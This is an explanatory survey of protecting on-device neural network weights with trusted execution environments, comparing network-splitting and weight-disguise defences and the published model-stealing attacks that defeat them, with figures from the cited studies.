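# Protecting neural network weights and architecture on edge devices with trusted execution environments and two-branch substitute models

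## What is at risk on the device, and what does a trusted execution environment protect?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. Companies increasingly ship these networks inside phones, cameras and small computer boards instead of running them on a server. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, gives the usual reasons: the user's data stays on the device, answers arrive sooner, and the feature works without a connection. But the developer loses control of the network, because anyone who has the device also has a copy of the network and may be able to extract it and use it elsewhere.

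One proposed remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory and code the ordinary operating system cannot read. Chip makers designed TEEs for small jobs such as key management, and running a neural network is a larger one. Much of the research therefore concerns how to divide a network between the TEE and the ordinary system, and how much an attacker can learn from the part outside. One family of designs, the two-branch substitute, retrains the network as two parallel branches, one inside the TEE and one outside, with the aim of making the exposed branch of little use alone.

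### Layers, weights and architecture

A network processes its input, an image for instance, in a series of layers. In a dense (or fully connected) layer, each unit takes all the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *a*. For a unit with three inputs this gives

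output = *a*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

A common choice for *a* is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

Image networks rely mainly on convolution layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position using the same weights. The resulting grid records where some pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of texture. A layer has many kernels, and each produces one grid, called a channel. The channels together form the layer's feature map.

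*MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an early two-branch design, describes a convolution layer by five numbers: input channels, output channels, kernel size, and the width of the feature map before and after. Its example, [3, 64, 5, 32, 28], turns a 32 by 32 pixel colour image into 64 channels of 28 by 28. This layer has 4,800 weights (3 × 64 × 5 × 5), not counting biases, but outputs 50,176 numbers for a single image. The difference matters when a network is split between a TEE and the rest of the device, because the feature maps have to pass between the two.

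Batch normalisation often follows a convolution. For each channel it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of examples; in the finished network they are constants. The step makes training more stable. It also gives each channel a number, γ, that roughly indicates how much the channel matters. If γ is close to zero, the channel's output hardly varies with the input, and a designer can usually remove the channel with little loss of accuracy.

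The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label.

A neural network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. A mobile model file, such as Google's .tflite or Apple's .mlmodel, holds both the architecture and the weights, along with the input and output formats and sometimes the list of labels, so a thief who copies a readable file has most of a working product.

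Most of a model's cost comes from its weights, since training them takes labelled data and a great deal of computing. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a system for running language models inside Arm's TEE, says that developing such models may cost millions of dollars. Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a large study of mobile apps, estimate that the damage from one leaked model can also reach millions. Theft also makes other attacks easier. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of model extraction, note that an attacker with the weights can craft inputs that fool the model, get past a face check, or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

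The architecture is also worth hiding, because a developer may have trained many candidates before finding one both accurate and fast enough for a given chip, and a thief who learns the result skips that search. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, list architecture extraction next to weight theft among attacks on intellectual property. Some defences don't try to prevent it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, assume the attacker already has the architecture or an equivalent one, which leaves only the weights to defend. They argue that existing techniques can infer the architecture from the exposed part of the model or from its outputs.

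### How many models lie open

Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them, about 3,000 of them distinct. They then used ModelXRay, a tool from an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, to unpack the apps and look for readable model files. It recovered 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones. The gap implies that unprotected models appear in more apps, on average, than protected ones. The success rate also rose over the period, even though more defences had become available.

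These numbers are consistent with an earlier study in which Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, as summarized in *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling neural networks. The unprotected share ranged from 34% to 76% across three app stores.

The newest evidence concerns Apple's own system models, which do jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery charging. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 files in Apple's Core ML format from system images and devices, and found that 368 of them exposed learned parameters in plaintext. That proportion does not carry over to third-party apps, and the total includes copies of the same model on several platforms. The test for readable weights was also generous. Of the 281 raw weight files it flagged, 43 passed only on samples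 in which every value was the same, and a stricter test leaves 238. Even so, Apple evidently left many of its models readable although it had the means to encrypt them.

Encrypting a model file is easy and fast. Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both offer it to developers, and Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. But the processor needs plaintext weights to compute with, so the app decrypts the file into ordinary memory, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the model. Some developers also shipped the key inside the app. Sun and colleagues recovered one model from memory despite three layers of encryption; overall, *NeuroDeX* reports, models were still extracted from 66% of the apps that used protection.

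Extracting models from memory can be slow and difficult, however. Nayan and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' memory extraction tool on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted instrumentation, and others ran the model only for users with a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. These obstacles hamper a researcher surveying many apps much more than a competitor who wants one model and has months to get it.

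### How TrustZone and OP-TEE work

A TEE closes the gap that file encryption leaves open, because decryption and computation both take place in memory that the operating system cannot read. Phones and small boards usually rely on TrustZone hardware for this, which Arm introduced in 2003. Mann (2018), in *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*, explains that the hardware separates a Secure world from a Normal world and blocks software in the Normal world from reaching secure resources. The separation covers the processor, memory, interrupts and peripherals. The TEE is the Secure world, and TEE specifications call the Normal world the rich execution environment (REE). The REE includes Linux or Android, all ordinary apps, and usually the graphics processor (GPU) and any neural processing unit (NPU).

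The secure world has its own reserved range of the device's memory, called secure memory. The TrustZone Address Space Controller rejects unauthorised requests to that range. According to *ARM Security Extensions (TrustZone)*, a university course page, the chip's firmware configures this controller early in the boot process, before loading any normal-world software. The memory boundaries are therefore already set before a compromised Linux kernel can run.

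The secure world runs its own small operating system, the trusted OS, which hosts the trusted applications that do the protected work. The secure monitor, firmware that runs at the processor's highest privilege level, switches the processor between the two worlds. Most academic experiments on splitting neural networks use OP-TEE, an open-source trusted OS that runs alongside a Linux kernel on Arm Cortex-A processors.

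Suppose a camera app uses a trusted application to classify a picture. The app writes the picture into a shared buffer, which is unprotected memory that both worlds can read, and calls the trusted application through OP-TEE's driver in the Linux kernel. The driver issues a special instruction, the secure monitor call (SMC). The monitor then saves the normal world's state, restores the secure world's state and passes control to the trusted OS, which runs the trusted application. The trusted application reads the buffer, classifies the picture and writes the result back. The processor then returns to the normal world through the monitor. Each world switch, in either direction, takes time. The REE can access anything in the shared buffer.

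The network also has to reach the secure world. Secure memory is scarce and loses its contents when the power goes off, so the model is normally stored encrypted in the device's ordinary storage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, show the procedure on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap hobbyist board used throughout this literature. They store each layer as a separate encrypted object in the Linux file system. When the computation reaches a layer, the trusted application requests the matching object and the REE passes in the ciphertext. OP-TEE then decrypts it in the secure world, and the trusted application rebuilds the weight matrices from the bytes. An attacker in the REE can copy or delete the ciphertext but has no key to decrypt it.

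### What the attacker can and cannot do

Research on these systems generally assumes that the attacker has full control of the REE. This is realistic because the attacker is often the device's owner, and owners can jailbreak their phones. Outsiders can also exploit flaws in the operating system. *FlexServe* (2026), another system for protecting language models on phones, notes that Android depends on a Linux kernel with 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities.

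The attacker has root, the highest privilege in the ordinary operating system. In *MirrorNet*'s threat model, which is typical, the attacker can read or correctly infer the architecture and weights of whatever runs in the normal world, tell when the secure world starts to compute, and watch all data passing through the shared buffers, but cannot see inside the secure world. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both exclude attacks that extract information from the TEE through side channels, such as timing or power consumption, or through flaws in its software.

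The attacker can also use the model like anyone else, by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. The usual assumption is that the model outputs only the predicted label and that the scores behind it stay in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption against the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common on-device tasks, and all 24 returned only a label. The sample is small, and the assumption suits classifiers best. An app that ranks results or displays a confidence percentage needs more than a label.

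Model stealing means building a copy of a trained network that performs about as well as the original. In white-box stealing, the attacker can read the architecture and weights, so copying the model takes almost no effort. In black-box stealing, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must send in many inputs, record the label returned for each, and train a new network, called the surrogate model, on these pairs. When a network is divided between the REE and the TEE, the attacker can combine the two approaches by starting the surrogate from the exposed weights, filling the gaps with a model from the internet, and then training the whole surrogate on query results.

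Zhang and colleagues measure every such defence against a black-box baseline, which is the attacker's success when the entire model is in the TEE and only labels come out. No split can be expected to do better than this, since the labels have to come out in any case. An attacker can still learn from those labels, and the split designs that Zhang and colleagues review do not try to prevent this. In their experiments, the surrogate from a fully exposed model was 4.24 times as accurate as the one from the black-box baseline. A good split should bring the surrogate's accuracy down close to the baseline.

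How low the black-box baseline is depends partly on how many queries the attacker may make. Zhang and colleagues allow fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples, but TrustZone itself imposes no such limit. Nayan and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 queries would be visible in a device's power consumption, so a defender might notice and block them. That is a weak deterrent when the attacker owns the phone and can keep it plugged in. The baseline is best treated as the result for an attacker with limited data or time. A more persistent attacker would do better against any of these designs, including a network wholly inside the TEE.

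### Why the whole network seldom goes inside

Placing the complete network in the TEE would reach the black-box baseline by definition, and it would spare designers the trouble of deciding what to expose. The hardware stands in the way. As Moon, Kim and colleagues explain in *ASGARD*, a system that protects models with virtual machines instead of TrustZone, TrustZone divides a device's resources between the two worlds in advance, and manufacturers leave most of them to the normal world, where all apps can use them. The secure world typically gets 10 to 32 MB of memory and no accelerator, so that a network inside it has to run on the CPU alone. (Some newer designs do bring an accelerator into the protected side.)

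Sources disagree about how much memory the TEE has, even on a single board. For the Raspberry Pi 3B, *MirrorNet* gives a maximum of 16 MB, whereas Liu and colleagues, in their OP-TEE benchmark, report that around 30 MB is available to trusted applications by default. The board's software configuration determines how much memory is set aside, which may explain the difference. Neither amount would hold ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier whose weights take up more than 100 MB. A language model with eight billion weights, the size that *TZ-LLM* tests, needs about 8 GB at one byte per weight. The trusted application also needs memory for the feature maps it is processing.

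Loading one layer at a time gets around the memory limit, but in the OP-TEE benchmark it slowed computation considerably and saved only a little memory in typical use.

Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times for a network that runs entirely inside a TEE. This widely repeated number comes from Slalom, a 2018 system built on SGX, Intel's TEE for PC and server processors, so it was not measured on a phone or a small board. On Arm hardware, the isolation itself does not seem to cause most of the slowdown, since the TEE added only limited overhead when the OP-TEE benchmark ran a small dense network there. The lack of a GPU and the shortage of memory seem to be the larger causes, and both matter more as networks grow.

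These limits help explain why TEE protection for models remains largely a research topic. Moon and colleagues write that existing TrustZone-based solutions have not been adopted in practice. *THEMIS*, a paper on watermarking models after their release, also reports limited adoption in mobile products and notes the difficulty of supporting third-party models. Designers who want both the GPU's speed and the TEE's secrecy have mostly tried to divide the work between them, and the simplest way is to split an already trained network in two.

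## What does an attacker gain when a trained network is cut in two?

To split a trained network, a developer leaves its weights unchanged and chooses which of them to put in the TEE. The rest of the network runs in the REE, on the GPU if there is one, and the two sides exchange feature maps until the TEE produces the output. The network needs no retraining and loses no accuracy, because it still computes the same function. But the attacker can read every weight outside the TEE, so how much the attacker gains depends on which weights those are.

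### Four ways to choose the protected part

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts the last layers in the TEE to prevent membership inference, not model stealing. The late layers of an image network are more specific to the training data and carry more traces of individual examples. The early layers respond to general features, such as colours, that are useful for almost any task. An ordinary application computes layers 1 to *l* in the REE and passes the resulting feature map through a shared buffer to a trusted application, which computes layers *l* + 1 to *L* and returns the prediction.

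Mo and colleagues built this with OP-TEE on a HiKey 960, a development board comparable to a phone. It had 4 GB of ordinary memory and 16 MiB of secure memory, of which the trusted application could use 14 MiB. With only the output layer inside, inference took about 3% more CPU time on two small networks, AlexNet and VGG-7, and less than 2% more on six larger ones. Putting in as many layers as would fit increased the time for a single inference by up to ten times. Much of that seems to be start-up cost, since the device has to load the TEE's libraries, create the trusted application and allocate its memory, and later inferences on the same loaded model do not repeat these steps. (The 10% overhead that the abstract gives for a full TEE comes from training on the device, not from inference.)

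The defence worked very well against the attack it was designed to stop. One test used AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes. An attacker who could read the whole network picked out training images with 84.7% precision. Hiding the last layer reduced this to 51.1%, close to guessing. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference.

Serdab does the opposite and puts the first layers in the TEE. According to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues, Serdab was designed to protect users' pictures on an untrusted cloud server. Protecting the first few layers is a sensible way to do this because the feature maps after them no longer look much like the input, but it was never meant to stop a phone's owner from copying a model.

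Magnitude aims to protect the model by keeping in the TEE the ReLU steps and the 1% of individual weights with the largest absolute values, because changing even a few weights sharply reduces a network's accuracy. A layer's output is a sum of products, so the REE can add up most of the products and leave the rest to the TEE.

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) sends each eligible operation, such as a convolution or a ReLU, to the GPU with 80% probability, except the first two, which always stay in the TEE. It also multiplies the exposed weights by secret numbers whose effect the TEE later cancels. Shen and colleagues tested it on a server with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GPU, so its timings do not carry over to small boards.

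### Filling the gap with public weights

How well any of these splits protects the weights depends on what the attacker can substitute for the missing part. In their own stealing test, Shen and colleagues started the unknown weights at random values, and the resulting copy was about as poor as one made against a fully protected model. But developers usually start from a public model already trained on a large, general collection of pictures and continue training it on their private data, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can also download a public model and use its weights, instead of random values, as the starting point for the missing part.

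Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark around such an attacker. They reviewed 15 papers from 2018 to 2023, found that ten fitted their threat model, and sorted those into five types. They then tested one design of each type: the four above and ShadowNet, which disguises the exposed weights. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker works out the architecture and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
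2. The attacker overwrites the public model's weights with the exposed weights of the original model. Wherever the TEE hides a weight, the public one stays.
3. The attacker trains the resulting surrogate on labels from the original model.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the 1% limit on queries gives an attacker fewer than 500 labels, or fewer than five per class. In the black-box baseline, the attacker also starts from a public model and has the same query limit, but skips the second step. The difference between the two results measures how much the exposed weights help the attacker.

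The main experiments cover three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16_BN) and four datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces. For each of the 12 combinations, Zhang and colleagues measured the surrogate's accuracy on the test images and divided it by the baseline's. Li and colleagues report the same averages with two more networks, ResNet34 and VGG19_BN, which makes 20 combinations.

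| Design | Protected part | Surrogate accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average relative to baseline, 12 cases | Average relative to baseline, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28× | 4.57× |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.11% | 3.92× | 4.27× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.01% | 4.03× | 4.10× |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, ReLU steps | 74.84% | 3.91× | 3.85× |
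| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 79.28% | 3.76× | 4.20× |
| Black-box baseline | Whole network | 15.41% | 1.00× | 1.00× |

(Zhang and colleagues give 4.28 for the unprotected case in their results table and 4.24 in their introduction.)

The ResNet18 results show the damage more clearly than the averages. With fewer than 500 labels, the attacker's surrogate is right about 14% of the time if no weights are exposed, and 70% of the time if every layer except the last is exposed. The last layer was still the most useful one to hide in this case, probably because the attacker had to learn a new final layer for 100 classes from very few examples. On STL-10, which has only ten classes, hiding the last layer left the surrogate with 86.03% accuracy, against 87.45% for an outright copy.

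No design was reliably the best. SOTER did best on average over the 12 cases, but Magnitude did over the 20. Even if a developer could pick the most effective of the five designs for each of the 12 cases, the surrogate would still be 3.54 times as accurate as the baseline. Designs occasionally succeeded. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, Magnitude held the surrogate to 14.31% accuracy, close to the baseline of 12.07%, but with the same network on CIFAR-100 the surrogate reached 74.68%. It is hard to tell whether the 14.31% reflects real protection or a surrogate that trained badly on so few examples.

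The ratios should be interpreted with care because they depend on how weak the baseline attacker is. On UTKFace, the black-box surrogate already reached 45% to 49% accuracy, so even a perfect copy could only be about twice as accurate. A larger query budget would probably shrink all the ratios. But the raw accuracies also support the conclusion that, in most cases, the attacker ended up with a model nearly as good as the original.

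The benchmark also weakens DarkneTZ's result on membership inference. Mo and colleagues tested an attacker who had no access to the hidden last layer. The benchmark's attacker builds a surrogate model with a new last layer and reads the confidence scores from it. Against DarkneTZ with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this attack distinguished training images from other images with 81.10% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

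A real attacker might do better than the benchmark's surrogates, which learn only from labels, by also using the feature maps that pass between the REE and the TEE. Li and colleagues point out that if the TEE holds a single convolution layer and the attacker can see both its input and its output, the attacker can find the weights by solving a set of linear equations. The same holds for a dense layer, where *n* + 1 suitably different inputs determine a unit's *n* weights and its bias, provided the attacker sees the sum before any non-linear function is applied. If the TEE holds several layers, the attacker can train a replacement for them on the observed inputs and outputs. Designs that pass data back and forth between the REE and the TEE therefore need to mask the feature maps as well as hide the weights. DarkneTZ is less exposed because its protected layers come last, so the TEE needs to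 output only a label.

### How much would have to go inside?

A natural response is to put more of the network in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest amount that would be enough, which they call the "sweet spot". For a given design, let *C* be a configuration, such as "the last three layers inside". The sweet spot *C\** is then

*C\** = arg min Cost(*C*), subject to |Risk(*C*) − Risk(black-box)| < Δ.

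Risk(*C*) is the attack's success, measured here by the surrogate's accuracy, and Δ is the margin above the baseline that the developer will tolerate. Cost(*C*) is the share of the network's multiplications and additions performed in the TEE.

A layer's share of the computation can be very different from its share of the weights. The example convolution in *MirrorNet* has only 4,800 weights but needs about 7.5 million operations, because it applies each kernel at all 784 positions of its 28 by 28 output. A dense layer with 512 inputs and 100 outputs has 51,200 weights but needs about 100,000 operations. Protecting a final dense layer therefore adds little running time, even when the layer takes up a lot of memory.

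Zhang and colleagues varied each design from no protection to full protection and repeated the attack at every setting. They left out ShadowNet, whose level of protection can't be varied. To reduce model stealing to the black-box level, the TEE had to perform on average 82.13% of the computation when it protected the last layers, 94.88% for the first layers, 90.60% for the largest weights and 95.42% for random layers.

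These averages make the splits look slightly better than they usually were. When the TEE protected the last layers, eight of the 12 cases required protecting the entire network, and the other four required between 37% and 69%. When it protected the first layers, 11 of the 12 cases required everything. The exceptions followed no obvious rule. For example, AlexNet needed complete protection on CIFAR-10 but only 39.44% on STL-10. A developer would have to train and attack many configurations of each new model to look for its sweet spot, and often only full protection would be enough.

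The saving in time would be small as well. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that computation in a TEE is about 30 times slower than on a GPU. At that rate, a network with 82% of its computation inside the TEE would take about 25 times as long as one running entirely on the GPU, compared with 30 times for a network wholly inside. These figures leave out the time spent moving feature maps back and forth, which would narrow the gap further. The ratio would be different on a board with a weak GPU or none, but splitting the network would also save less time there.

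Protecting the last layers works much better if the only concern is membership inference. It reduced that attack to the black-box level with an average of 16.51% of the computation inside the trusted execution environment. This supports Mo and colleagues' intuition that the last layers store traces of the training examples reasonably well, although protecting the single layer they recommended was not enough. The intuition doesn't extend to the network's general ability to classify, which is what a thief wants.

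### Why the exposed layers give so much away

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the order in which developers do things: they train the network first and partition it afterwards. Fine-tuning starts from public weights and repeatedly adjusts each one by

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where *L* is the error on the private training examples and η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. Unless the developer deliberately freezes some layers, this update reaches every layer. By the end of training, all the weights have moved away from their public values in directions that depend on the private data. Any cut the developer then makes will leave some of these changes outside the TEE.

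This helps explain why such different designs failed in such similar ways. The attacker can read the private changes in the exposed layers directly, and public weights are often a reasonable approximation of the hidden layers. The few hundred queries are needed only to make the two sets of weights work together. This also explains why Shen and colleagues saw so little leakage in their own test, which filled the hidden layers with random weights, a much worse substitute.

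The diagnosis supports the strong recommendation that nothing outside the TEE should have been through private training. *Amulet* (2025), a later design for protected inference, raises a similar objection to exposing whole layers, because the unprotected part still holds some of what the original model learned. But exposed layers may not all be equally useful to a thief, since a layer may change during training and still work much like the public version. If most of the valuable changes are in a few places, a developer might be able to find and protect only those.

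### Protecting only the critical tensors

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *TensorShield*. (They are not the Sun and colleagues who wrote *Mind Your Weight(s)*.) They work with tensors, here meaning blocks of weights such as those of a single convolution. These blocks can lie anywhere in the network. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a related system, SecureQNN, that assesses how sensitive each layer of a model is.

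TensorShield gives each tensor a score with two factors:

score = (average of ∂L/∂w × Δw over the tensor's weights) × (1 − cos(A_original, A_public)).

The first factor estimates how much recent changes Δw to the tensor's weights helped reduce the training error. It is an average, so large tensors don't score highly just because they contain many weights. The second factor compares the original model with the public one. For each model, Grad-CAM produces a heat map *A* of the parts of an image that influence the decision at that point in the network. If the two maps match, their cosine similarity is 1 and the score is zero, however important the tensor is. Hiding the tensor would then achieve little, because the attacker could get the same ability from the public model.

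The developer then protects the highest-scoring tensors and simulates the theft with the rest. Fully training a surrogate takes about 100 passes through the data (epochs), which is too slow to repeat for every possible selection. Sun, Jiang and colleagues noticed that they could predict the outcome of the theft from the start of training. A selection is good enough if the surrogate's error starts as high, and falls at the same rate, as it would with the whole model hidden. This shortened the check to 10.9 epochs on average. The goal is for the surrogate to score no more than a set margin, such as one percentage point, above the black-box baseline.

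In tests with four networks and four datasets, the surrogate was 1.03 times as accurate as the baseline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield needed to protect only about 8% of the weights. Protecting the last four layers, as DarkneTZ does, covered more than 85% of the weights but failed to stop the theft. This is fairly strong evidence that which weights are protected matters more than how many. The 8% is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 82% to 95%, because those figures measure computation.

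TensorShield was also faster than running the whole network in the TEE. On a HiKey 960, ResNet18 classified a CIFAR-100 image in 0.124 seconds with TensorShield and 0.299 seconds with the whole network in the TEE. Across all tests, the average speedup was 4.32 times on this board and 2.11 times on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which lacks usable GPU acceleration. The experiments assumed 64 MB of secure memory on the HiKey and 32 MB on the Raspberry Pi, which is generous for such boards.

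TensorShield gets part of its speed by not requiring every protected tensor to be in the TEE. For larger images, it disguises some critical tensors and runs them on the GPU, so its security then depends on the disguise as well as on the selection of tensors. *MirageNet* (2026) describes a weakness of disguising only some of the weights. Ordinary weights form a smooth curve when sorted by value, and the disguised ones show up as irregularities. An attacker can use these to identify the critical weights and concentrate on them, although the irregularities don't directly reveal the weights' values.

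TensorShield only partly fixes the diagnosed problem. The exposed weights have still been through private training, so some private information remains outside the TEE. The results suggest that most of this information is of little use to a thief who already has a public model. However, this was measured for only one kind of attack, and it is a weaker assurance than keeping all private training inside the TEE. Sun, Jiang and colleagues used the same stealing method, Knockoff Nets, with the same 1% query limit to select the tensors and to test the protection. A thief with more data or a different method might find value in tensors that the simulation marked as safe.

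Their models were also less accurate than Zhang and colleagues' models, which left less for the attacker to steal. Their ResNet18 reached 60.72% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 80% in the earlier benchmark. A test on the more accurate models, with an attacker who did not share the defender's assumptions, would be more convincing.

Still, TensorShield has a practical advantage for developers who already have a trained model and cannot easily retrain it, because TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, requires developers to decide what the TEE will hold before private training begins.

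## Can the exposed weights be disguised?

Disguising the weights is the other main way to run a trained network on the GPU without revealing it. TensorShield does this for a few critical tensors, and SOTER multiplies exposed weights by secret numbers. Designs that rely fully on disguise alter the weights of every large layer and give only the altered versions to the REE, which does the heavy multiplication with them. The TEE then corrects the results. As with a plain split, the developer doesn't have to retrain the network. Security depends on whether an attacker can work out the original weights from the altered ones.

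### Multiplying outside and restoring inside

Consider a dense layer with two inputs and two units, and ignore the biases. Each column of the matrix W holds one unit's weights. To disguise them, multiply the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swap the columns:

```
W  =  | 2   1 |        W' =  | 2  10 |
      | 1   3 |              | 6   5 |
```

For the input (3, 4), the layer should output 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and 3×1 + 4×3 = 15. The REE uses W′ and gets 30 and 50. The TEE swaps these to 50 and 30, then divides them by 5 and 2 to recover the correct outputs, 10 and 15.

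In general, W′ = WDΠ, where D is a matrix with the scale factors on its diagonal and Π is a permutation matrix, which reorders columns. The TEE restores the output with Y = Y′Π⁻¹D⁻¹, which takes little computation. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a common size in language models, needs 589,824 multiplications per input vector, but restoring its output takes only 768 divisions. Convolutions work the same way, with a kernel in place of a column and a channel in place of a single output.

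The TEE also has to hide the numbers it sends out, or an attacker could solve for the layer's weights. It adds a random mask to the input and later subtracts the mask's effect from the output. With the mask (7, 1), the REE receives (10, 5) instead of (3, 4) and returns 50 and 125. The TEE has calculated beforehand that the mask alone produces 20 and 75, so it subtracts these to get 30 and 50 and continues as before.

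In practice, designers round all values to integers and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. A mask drawn evenly from all possible values then makes every masked value equally likely, whatever the input was. The attacker learns nothing from it as long as the TEE never reuses the mask. (TEESlice encrypts feature maps for the same reason.)

Masking only works for linear steps, because the TEE cannot subtract the mask's effect after a non-linear step such as ReLU. The TEE therefore has to compute the non-linear steps itself, so feature maps cross its boundary in both directions at almost every layer.

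### ShadowNet and GroupCover

*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020; final version 2023) turned this principle into a working system for convolutional networks. In the paper's example, a layer with 64 kernels gains 12 random filler kernels. The developer multiplies each real kernel by a secret number, adds one of the fillers to it, and shuffles all 76 kernels. The REE applies every kernel, so it also computes each filler's output on its own. The TEE then restores each real channel by subtracting the matching filler's output and dividing by the secret number, which requires no convolution.

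Sun and colleagues prove that the disguised kernels are compatible with many possible originals, and that an attacker cannot tell which is the true one. For a layer of 16 kernels, there are about 2²⁶⁸ possibilities. But they assume that all of these are equally likely, which is false if the developer started from a public model, because the true weights will then be close to the public ones.

Their stealing test copied the disguised kernels into a surrogate and trained only the other layers. With 10,000 queries, the surrogate reached 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.2% when the copied kernels were random numbers. The disguised weights are therefore useless as they stand, but this test did not check whether the disguise can be removed either, so an attacker may still be able to remove it.

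Other researchers soon managed to. According to *Amulet*, the benchmark work behind TEESlice showed that attackers can exploit the statistical resemblance between disguised and public weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GroupCover*, traced the problem to weak randomisation in the existing schemes and recovered about 97% of the secret model. (Ziqi Zhang, who led the benchmark study, worked on this paper too.)

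Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a replacement called GroupCover. The developer sorts a layer's weight vectors into groups, replaces each vector with a secret mixture of the vectors in its group, and then shuffles the results. The researchers report protection comparable to the black-box baseline and 19% overhead relative to an unprotected model.

But undoing a mixture takes more work than undoing a scale factor. If the layer with 768 outputs had eight groups, the TEE would need 73,728 multiplications per input vector instead of 768 divisions. That is still an eighth of the original layer's work, on a much slower processor. Most later designers of protection for language models considered this too much computation and used only scaling and shuffling.

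### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Scaling and shuffling have a weakness: they preserve the direction of each weight vector. Scaling changes only the vector's length, and shuffling only moves it to another place in the matrix. In the two-by-two example, the weights (2, 1) became (10, 5), but the first is still twice the second.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned vector was 0.0006 away from its public original and 0.80 from the next closest public vector. An attacker with the public model can therefore match each disguised vector to its original by comparing directions.

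Wang and colleagues built an attack on this, ArrowMatch, and tested it against ShadowNet, SOTER and three newer schemes (TSQP, TransLinkGuard and Tempo). They used the text models BERT and GPT-2, the latter in two sizes, and the image classifier ViT. The attacker had the same 1% limit on labels as in the earlier benchmark. On average, the surrogate was 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times when the model was fully exposed.

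In a test with ViT on CIFAR-100, ShadowNet looked safe when the attacker used its disguised weights unchanged. A surrogate that started from them reached 1.22% accuracy, about the same as guessing among 100 classes. After ArrowMatch, the surrogate reached 89.50%, close to the 92.76% from a fully exposed model and far above the baseline of 44.08%. ShadowNet's fillers did not help, and Wang and colleagues consider such additions easy to remove.

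ArrowMatch works only if the model was derived from a public one. Wang and colleagues accept that the lighter disguises may still be adequate for a network trained from scratch, but most developers can't afford to train one that way.

The same paper proposes a repair called ArrowCloak. Besides scaling each weight vector *w*, the developer adds some multiple of a secret vector *v*, which is the same for the whole layer:

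*w*′ = *p* *w* + *q* *v*.

The numbers *p* and *q* differ from vector to vector. If *v* is (3, 4), *p* is 5 and *q* is 1, the weights (2, 1) become (13, 9), which point in a different direction. For the input (3, 4), the REE returns 75. The TEE computes the product of the input and *v*, which is 25, subtracts it to get 50, and divides by 5 to get the correct 10. It needs that product only once per input vector, however many columns the layer has, so the correction takes little more computation than with scaling alone.

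ArrowCloak reduced the surrogate's accuracy to an average of 1.10 times the baseline. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would amount to solving learning with errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. LWE involves solving a set of linear equations that contain small random errors.

### How ArrowCloak failed

The defence lasted about a year. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) first object to the security argument. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires showing that any method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE, but Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to look like an LWE problem. The weights and errors in that equation also lack the independence and randomness that LWE requires. Chiang and colleagues had pointed out a flaw in the argument a few weeks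 earlier.

ArrowCloak's proof is flawed, and the scheme itself can also be broken. It adds a different multiple of *v* to each vector, so all the additions lie along the same line. Together they form a matrix of rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of a single vector. An attacker can't see this pattern in any one disguised vector but can detect it by examining the whole layer. Once the attacker estimates the shared direction and removes it, the vectors again resemble those of the public model closely enough to be identified.

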